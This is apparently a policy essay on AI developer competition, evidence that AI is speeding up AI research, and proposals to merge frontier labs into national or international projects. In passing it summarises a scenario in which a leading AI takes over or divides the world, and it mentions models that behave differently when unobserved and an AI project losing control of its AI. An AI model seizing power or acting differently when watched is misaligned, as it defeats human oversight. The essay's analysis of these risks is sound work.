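A big ratio of effective compute may also matter less than it sounds. Beren points out that developers have had to double their training resources for each further fixed improvement in a model's predictions. Nobody knows how much 5.6 times the effective compute would help in a contest between two companies or two AI systems.

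### Evidence that AI now speeds up AI research

Naam's claim that no company had turned a lead into faster progress was reasonable in March 2026, but by November there was evidence against it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far at whether a frontier company's own models are speeding up its research. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models.

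METR's public analysis relied on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

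The speed-up was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks this argument fails once unreleased models are included. The speed-up may also have started before anyone outside knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

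Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to

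√(labour × experiment compute),

so a threefold gain from labour alone requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a smaller gain and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about twelve.

An earlier estimate was much lower. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the same kind of formula gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, and between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code. The models improved between July and October, and the July figure assumed that AI helped only with coding. Even so, 2.8 is far below ten, and part of the speed-up may well have another cause.

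The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't.

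This fits one of METR's own results. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR offered two other possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

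Nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to rule out from public data. METR's researchers saw more than the public did and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. It seems more likely than not that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, but the size of the speed-up, a factor of two, is much less certain than its existence.

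### One company or several

A second set of data comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

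It is easy to read too much into that number. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the bend as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up on delayed progress, and it should flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

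Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. Two general capability indices show no bend at the same date, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15 points higher on Anthropic's index because of reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

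Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, published in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the individual figures. Three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and the best released model, Fable 5.2, is at 0.237. Among the released models, loss has fallen no faster since April than in the year before. Among the unreleased ones, it fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

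OpenAI and Anthropic both show some kind of speed-up, but Anthropic is the only one where an outside body has examined the causes and credited most of the speed-up to AI. Google has published no comparable curve, and neither have the Chinese labs, as far as the public record shows. This affects the forecast because a speed-up shared by OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the gap between them at roughly the same number of months while both pulled further ahead of slower developers. The field could shrink to two or three developers without producing one winner, an outcome Beren calls an AI oligopoly.

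Anthropic's figures also show that a leaderboard can reveal little about a leader's real position. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look close on the company's index, at 179.4 and 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only in the public one. But Anthropic's unreleased November model scores 186.3, and the company had an unreleased model above Fable 5.2's level by September. At the pace of Anthropic's recent models, the November model is perhaps two to four months ahead of the best one it sells. OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model too, but nobody has published its score on this index.

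### How followers keep up

None of this gives a leader a lasting advantage if others can copy it quickly, and so far they have copied a lot.

Distillation has attracted the most attention. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans that July (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). One US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second explanation is more plausible, because distillation alone would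 not teach a company how to run a large training cluster, but the American official may have seen unpublished evidence.

Distillation is limited because a follower can only copy a model it can query. This matters little while companies sell their best models. But if a leader keeps its best model for its own research, as Anthropic did with its unreleased November model, the follower can learn only from a system the leader has already surpassed. Distillation, the most useful way to catch up, therefore becomes less effective just when a leader would be starting to pull away.

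Methods can also spread when researchers change jobs, or when a rival hears that something works and so avoids trying things that don't. Reasoning training is a good example, if nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's advantage from it lasted about a year before Anthropic caught up and passed OpenAI. Naam can fairly count that as evidence for his view, but it also means that a company with plenty of money, chips and talent took about a year to match a method whose existence was public.

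Publication used to spread much of this knowledge between developers, and it now spreads less. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries about a future in which the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining "a handful of secretive labs". METR's assessment provides an example of this secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A company would have little reason to hide such details if it thought its rivals already had them or could soon get them.

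Theft is the quickest way to catch up, because a follower that steals the leader's weights has its current model the same day. Anthropic seems to take this danger seriously. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into protecting its weights and into alignment research. But a thief gets only the current model, and still needs the chips to run enough copies of it to do research and the knowledge to train the next one.

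Limited compute constrains every developer, and this probably does more than the lack of secrecy to keep the richest companies level with each other. By Cotra's formula, if AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and the follower's five times, and both have equal compute, the leader's methods improve only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast as the follower's. If the follower has one and a half times as much compute as the leader, roughly OpenAI's margin over Anthropic at the end of 2025, the ratio drops to about 1.15, so a leader with better AI but less compute can easily fail to pull away.

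By the same arithmetic, a company with a sixth of the leader's compute and equally good AI would improve its methods at only about 40 percent of the leader's rate. It could make up some of the difference by copying. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a single run takes less compute than outsiders had assumed. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, practice tasks and generated training data use so much of it. A company that learned a training recipe would therefore have enough compute to follow it, but discovering the next one takes much more.

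Revenue may yet give one developer the self-reinforcing advantage that Naam could not find. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observed that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and that revenue pays for more compute. That compute would produce better models, which would attract more customers and bring in more revenue. However, Anthropic's growth slowed sharply over the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's picked up, so this loop has not yet put either company far ahead of the other.

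### The lead that AI 2027 assumed

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of an intelligence explosion. It has probably done more than any other recent work to sustain the one-developer picture, and it is easy to misremember as a story about a company with no serious competition.

The leading company in the scenario, OpenBrain, has rivals less than a year behind it, by Low's account. It often keeps its best models for internal research instead of selling them, and those models speed up the work on their successors. In Beren's summary of the endings, OpenBrain's AI either takes over the world or agrees to divide it with the second most powerful AI, built by the Chinese company DeepCent. The scenario thus starts with a lead of months, which faster research makes decisive. Today's lags are consistent with that starting point, so they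 do not refute the scenario.

Low objects to the economics of *AI 2027*. He thinks the scenario gives the leading developer nearly unlimited capital and lets it charge implausible prices, such as $10,000 a month for an AI software engineer, even though close rivals would undercut it. He also quotes a review by Jack Wiseman, who pointed out that research output in the scenario depends mostly on compute for experiments, and that the compute budget depends on revenue forecasts that Wiseman found ungrounded.

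Selling AI has held developers back much less than Low expected. The scenario drew on a forecast that OpenAI could reach $100 billion of annual revenue by mid-2027. OpenAI was at about $50 billion in November 2026, but Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. Low's point about dependence has held up better, since both companies still rent their computers and make large losses.

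Low's reasoning also has a gap, because investors and suppliers with a say in what the leader does may not want it to slow down. Many would like it to win by as much as possible. His argument is mainly about who controls the leading company. Unless a supplier is also a competitor, as Google is for Anthropic, the argument doesn't support the claim that rivals will keep pace. Low concedes that these economic ties matter less and less once superintelligence exists.

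Recent criticism of the *AI 2027* timeline has been that it is too slow, rather than too fast. Mowshowitz puts METR's twofold speed-up several months ahead of that timeline. Cotra, who thanks Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for comments on her essay, writes that a naive extrapolation points to much shorter timelines than their team had projected, with superintelligence arriving within a year. She says this holds only if the acceleration compounds. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast a twofold speed-up of research for about early 2028.

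An early speed-up supports the scenario's mechanism more than its ending. The scenario depends on AI making AI research faster, which it apparently does. It also depends on the leader gaining more from this than its closest rivals, and there is little evidence for that.

### Which claim the competition undermines

The evidence is against the claim that one developer is now well ahead. At least three companies have led within a year, and even with a generous allowance for unreleased models, any one company's lead would be a matter of months. Sacks was right about this early on.

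The claim that one developer will reach transformative AI with a useful lead is weaker than it was, but it has not been refuted. Each year that followers keep up is some evidence that they can continue to. But that record comes from a period when companies sold their best models soon after training them and people did nearly all the research, and both conditions are changing. People who were confident in 2014 that a single project would arrive far ahead should be less confident today, as should people whom Sacks persuaded in 2025 that none could.

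Competition has little bearing on the claim that the first developer to reach transformative AI could prevent the others from doing so. Whether it could depends on how long attack and defence take, which benchmark scores don't measure. The number of rivals matters a little, because a leader with four close competitors has to stop all four and may lose its advantage if it fails to stop even one.

Scores from a common test of the leaders' unreleased models could settle some of this. If the gap between the models were widening, the case for a single winner would become much stronger. Naam's view would start to look right if the scores stayed close through another year of faster research. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a loss curve, but they measured loss on different text, so the curves can't show which company is ahead or whether the gap between them is growing.

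## The view that rival developers should be merged into one project

Someone can agree with Sacks that several companies are evenly matched and conclude that this is the problem. A company has much more reason to cut its safety tests short if it expects a competitor to release a better model next month than if its closest competitor is more than a year behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to skimp on safety and security, that AI companies are already doing so, and that the damage could grow as AI becomes more capable.

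If he is right, a crowded field strengthens the case for a merger, because there is more rivalry to remove. Suppose five companies would each like to spend three more months on testing. Each would risk falling behind unless the other four did the same, and would want proof that they had. A merged project could decide to wait without needing rivals to agree. It could also let every safety researcher study every model, and it would no longer pay for the same experiment five times.

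How much rivalry a merger removes depends on which developers it includes. Ten developers, five American and five Chinese, form 45 pairs of rivals. If the United States merges its five, six developers and 15 pairs remain. If China then merges its five as well, the only remaining pair is the American and Chinese projects, the rivalry that worries governments most. Counting pairs is a crude measure, since a close rival matters more than a distant one. Results from formal models of AI races are also mixed on how much danger each extra rival adds.

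Even among domestic developers, a merger may reduce racing less than it seems. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out that teams inside a single project can race each other, and that a government could regulate the race between separate companies instead of merging them. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals.

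### A national project

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), is the best-known account of a national merger. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the US government to notice AGI late and then move very fast, as it did in March 2020, when Congress responded to Covid with spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without literal nationalisation, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, or with the labs as defence contractors.

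Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for merging the labs, including protection from Chinese espionage and the danger of leaving one chief executive in command of a decisive weapon. His reason most relevant to rivalry is that Western labs may need to use part of their lead to solve safety problems, which they can do only if they coordinate. He doubts that regulation could achieve this. During an intelligence explosion, the situation would change every week, and somebody would have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run by three months while a foreign rival caught up. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would handle it worse.

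In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar-sounding proposal. Its top recommendation of 32, MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. But the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and offered no specific investment strategy, according to a news report quoted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. Such a programme could pay several companies without merging them. It also had a different purpose, since the case for a merger rests on ending a race rather than winning one. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay published the day the Commission reported, calls the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

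*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a legal route to a real monopoly. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts that serve national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used these powers to take up most of the available compute, outsiders would have too little for a frontier training run, without the government having to own any labs. People disagree about whether the Act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

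Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is a good idea. Her design addresses the worry that a project built to win would be unable to stop. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or block new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

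Some people support nationalisation mainly for reasons other than racing. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from oligarchs. A state could do that and still run five separate labs, so public ownership and a merger are different policies.

### MacAskill's international project

International proposals vary in how much they would centralise AI development. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would allow only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Some of these would pool only safety research, which would leave the number of developers unchanged.

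The philosopher William MacAskill has published one of the most concrete designs, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He based it on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and he expects many of the design's details to be wrong.

The United States would found the project with eight allies. Four of them (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with it, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. China could join on those terms, but MacAskill does not include it as a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

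Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10^27 operations, and would have to accept oversight to check that such a model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, and would fund training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Several of today's developers might therefore continue as contractors, though they could no longer decide for themselves what to build next.

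The limit of 10^27 operations already looks too high, because by Kaplan's figures a company could build a frontier model outside the monopoly with less than a tenth of that compute. MacAskill would let the project change the limit, and the project would probably have to lower it repeatedly as training methods improved.

Non-member countries that stayed below the limit and did not attack members would count as in good standing. They would receive a share of the equity, cheap access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

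The hardest part of the design is limiting the power of the country that hosts most of the industry. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent together, and countries in good standing 10 percent, with the remaining 23 percent for sale. Votes follow equity, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the vote and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If everyone outside the founding group objected, the United States would need the votes of almost all the other founders, because the founders together would hold only 67 percent.

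The sale of shares could create a loophole that lets the United States reach two thirds of the vote by itself. Companies may buy some of the 23 percent, but only countries may vote. If companies bought all of it and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent. The only remaining check in the voting would then be the rule that six founders must agree.

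MacAskill also wants physical checks, since votes would mean little if the host country seized the machines. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could read them without six of the nine founders. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that hides a key in a curve and gives each holder one point on it. The curve would be a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to determine, so five founders together could learn nothing about the key. The scheme protects a stored copy better than one in use, because the weights must be readable while the model runs.

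MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to give foreign governments kill switches. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, describes a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. In return for accepting such limits, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to advanced chips. If it refused, its allies could threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips. MacAskill thinks such threats become plausible only once governments believe that superintelligence is close.

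He favours the plan tentatively, and less than he used to, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development only modestly. He wrote that in January 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, so that reason has probably weakened. His other reason is that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment, and METR's assessment provides little evidence about that.

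### A voluntary merger

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to a voluntary merger. It committed "to stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's promise to help a value-aligned competitor assumes that one other project will be visibly ahead, which fits a field with one leading developer much better than it fits the present. If Anthropic and Google both had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, OpenAI would have to choose which to help, and its help might intensify the race between them. OpenAI could also say that it was just as close, in which case the promise would never apply. OpenAI would also be the judge of whether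 its competitor was value-aligned.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) leaves it out and refers to periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts". But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, requires the company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it is preparing to honour it.

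Rival developers came closest to merger talks in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had removed Altman and was looking for a successor. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board approached Dario Amodei about combining the two companies, partly to persuade him to take the job. The idea did not get far. Antitrust law would be another obstacle today, since the merger would combine two of the three leading developers.

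### One body for pre-training, many companies for the rest

Hadshar and Davidson also sketch a partial merger that would centralise the most expensive step and leave the rest to the market.

1. One project does all frontier pre-training in the West. Nobody else may increase the effective compute that goes into it.
2. The project tests each model for catastrophic dangers. It does only the further training that this requires, including turning models into research agents.
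3. More than five private companies get access to the models. They fine-tune them, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.
4. The law bars the project from doing anything else. It cannot sell services, lobby or set monopoly prices, and outsiders watch it closely.

In theory, this would end the Western race to train ever larger models while leaving customers with several suppliers. The project would also have less power than one that both built and sold AGI, though nobody has shown that the limits on it would hold once it had far better AI than the people policing it.

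The boundary between the first and third steps has weakened. OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a model after pre-training. If five companies can each add that much to a shared model, they can race each other at that stage. The central project could take over reinforcement learning too, but the companies would then have little left to do beyond packaging the model, and the arrangement would be close to a full merger.

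### What pooling compute would gain

A merger could lengthen a country's lead as well as calm its domestic race, because the merged project would have everybody's compute. If the leader has a share s of the total and effective compute grows G-fold a year, pooling multiplies the leader's compute by 1/s, which is worth

12 × log(1/s) / log(G) months

of progress. Take a leader with 30 percent of the total. Pooling gives it 1/0.30, or 3.3 times as much. At tenfold growth a year, the gain is 12 × log₁₀(3.3), or about six months. These numbers are illustrative, but 30 percent is close to OpenAI's share of the compute that the five big American developers used at the end of 2025.

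The same formula shows how the number of developers affects the gain. For simplicity, the table assumes that they are all the same size.

| Developers before the merger | Gain in compute for each | Worth, if effective compute grows tenfold a year | Worth, if it grows a hundredfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 3 times | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 5 | 5 times | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |
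| 10 | 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |

Merging developers gains more when the field is crowded than when a few developers dominate it. The gain in months shrinks as progress speeds up, even though the advantage in compute stays the same.

Berg and Ho (2025) reached a larger figure in Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, where they estimated that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring scaling forward by about a year. Their figure is larger mostly because they compared the gain with the growth of training compute, which was about fourfold a year, so a fourfold gain is worth about a year. Effective compute grows faster, so the same gain would be worth about seven months of overall progress.

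They thought a national project with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and some two years ahead of trend. Their estimate left out many political obstacles, and they warned that such a large increase would need time-consuming trial runs. Judging by Kaplan's figures, the size of the largest possible run is probably not what holds developers back, which is another reason for caution.

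A merged project might gain more by spending the extra compute on experiments. By Cotra's formula, a project with 3.3 times the experiment compute and the same staff would improve its methods about 1.8 (√3.3) times as fast. This speedup would last as long as the project kept its larger share of compute, whereas the six-month gain would come only once.

Pooling compute has practical limits. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computers, so merging the two companies would combine leases on different chips in different places. A monopoly would also need to include the cloud companies, because most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs.

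### Slower, and perhaps worse run

A single project could easily waste its small gain of six months. Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and MacAskill worries that an incompetent project could lose control of its AI. If the merged project worked at 80 percent of the old leader's pace, it would use up the gain in a little over two and a half years. At half the old leader's pace, the gain would last about one year.

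The atomic bomb project, Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent, started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. Leo Szilard, who had drafted the letter, believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* adds that progress in AI depends more on a large network of firms than on secluded scientists.

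Advocates of a merger can reply that they want AI to develop more slowly, at least at the dangerous moments. MacAskill says he would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers gained the ability to stop and start. The reply answers the complaint that a merged project would be slow, but not the complaint that it would be badly run, because a badly run project may also be slow at testing and at noticing its mistakes.

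A merger would also reduce the variety of research. OpenAI's work on reasoning models succeeded, and its competitors copied it. In a single project, one sceptical manager could have ended that line of research for everybody. A merged project could fund competing teams to guard against this, but that would bring back some of the rivalry.

Some opponents reject government control altogether. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

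### China's response

If the US merged its AI developers, China might merge its own labs, speed up and try harder to steal model weights. Hadshar and Davidson think the merger could also provoke a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. They conclude that the American lead might stay the same or shrink.

The pooling formula also implies that a country gains more from merging its labs when its leading developer holds a smaller share of the country's frontier compute. Suppose, hypothetically, that this share is 20 percent in China and 30 percent in the United States. If both countries merge their labs while compute grows tenfold a year, the Chinese project gains 8.4 months and the American one 6.3, so the American lead shrinks by about two months.

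A bigger danger is that one side attacks to stop the other from winning. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that a government might strike first because it feared, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival, and she favours a faster and more open race. On her reasoning, a secret national project would be among the worst options, because rivals would have to guess what it had achieved.

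The main reply is that a longer lead lets the leader slow down. If the merged project is ten months ahead instead of four, it can spend six of them on safety and still finish first. Whether it would do so depends on politics. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it especially awkward to tell voters it had decided to wait.

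MacAskill's project deals with this better than a national one would, because China would get equity and trade in return for staying below the limit. But the United States would still be the largest shareholder, and Chinese leaders might put little trust in a promise about sovereignty from an American-controlled superintelligence.

### More owners and more possible outsiders

Every additional developer makes a merger more valuable and harder to carry out. If each owner had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 81 percent with two owners, 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten. Owners also have a reason to hold out, because if four of five developers merged and slowed down for safety, the fifth could take the lead by carrying on.

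Buying out every developer would be very expensive. Anthropic was valued at $800 billion in April 2026, on par with OpenAI, according to Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026). Buying both at that price would have cost $1.6 trillion, more than six times the peak annual cost of the Apollo programme, which Berg and Ho put at about $244 billion in today's terms. Chips would have been an additional cost. Elon Musk's AI business now belongs to a company valued at $1.25 trillion when it was formed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Google and Meta would have to separate their labs from much larger businesses.

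A government can avoid most of these costs by using compulsion or contracts. Under the Defense Production Act it would need the companies' cooperation but would not have to buy their shares, and MacAskill's project would hire developers without owning them. Some engineers would probably refuse to work for a project they were forced into, and could leave to found a new company or work abroad. Whoever runs the merger therefore has to keep outsiders from getting enough compute to compete for as long as the monopoly is meant to last.

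### Whether a merger will happen anyway

Some people think the debate doesn't matter because they expect centralisation to happen anyway. Aschenbrenner calls the project he describes inevitable and concludes that starting early would be better than a chaotic last-minute takeover. Hadshar and Davidson agree that, if a single project is coming, it is better to start working on a good version soon, but they think none of the three usual arguments for inevitability succeeds.

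One argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs make fewer projects likely, but not necessarily only one. Two projects can both make a profit if the total revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. If they split revenue of $100 billion equally and each spend $40 billion on training, each makes $10 billion. A single project would make $60 billion and halve the total spent on training, but competing developers would not necessarily end up with this cheaper arrangement.

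Their condition is a little too generous, because two competitors would undercut each other's prices. If competition cut total revenue from $100 billion to $60 billion, each project would earn $30 billion against a cost of $40 billion, and one would eventually have to leave or find a patient investor. Still, competition can produce better methods that lower the cost, and antitrust law works against a monopoly. Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading players as costs rose, which is close to the current field.

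A second argument is that one company will pull far ahead of the rest once AI automates AI research. Hadshar and Davidson take this risk seriously but think governments could prevent it. They could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, and require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with no more than a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. This would limit the lead to about 12 months if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or about four months if it grew a thousandfold. Today's leads are shorter than 12 months, so the rule would matter only if a company began to pull away. It would also give more companies the weights of powerful models, and the government would have to be able to enforce it against the most powerful company in the world.

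The remaining argument is that governments will insist on control once they see what AGI means for national security. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about how powerful and militarily important AI will become, but disputes that a government takeover follows. Hadshar and Davidson likewise expect heavy government involvement and note that it can take the form of contracts and partnerships. Aschenbrenner's own comparison supports them, since he suggested that the labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and those companies compete for its contracts.

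## The view that several developers should remain, under regulation

People who want to keep several developers usually accept that a race between them is dangerous, but they think regulation can reduce that danger. They think a single project would create a danger that is harder to contain, by concentrating power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a joint project of the United States and its allies, but also accepts that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, leaving power more concentrated.

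The most careful comparison of one Western AGI project with several is a research note that Hadshar and Davidson wrote for Forethought in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. The note, which they call rough, covers racing, concentration of power, and the security of model weights.

### Racing

Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. One reason the reduction may be small is that a company already gains by building safer systems if its customers want them and can tell which ones are safe.

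The second condition is hard to meet. A bank will notice if a model keeps making arithmetic errors, but it cannot easily detect that the model behaves differently when unobserved. The market therefore probably rewards everyday reliability more than protection against rare disasters, which leaves regulators with the harder task of ensuring that protection.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China, but they are unsure. It might provoke China to speed up, though it might also calm the race by lengthening the American lead.

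### How rivals check one another

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would have more power than any one of several projects would. They think the difference could be anything from slight to massive, depending on how concentrated power would become even with several projects and how well the single project was designed.

Rival developers employ the people best able to catch each other's misconduct. If a company trained its model to slant advice in favour of the company's political allies, researchers at a competitor would know how to look for the slant, and their employer would win customers by proving it. A congressional committee might be just as keen to find out but would lack the skill. If the companies merged, those researchers would work for the organisation they used to watch.

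They can only test what they can reach, however, and no competitor could examine the unreleased model that Anthropic had in November 2026.

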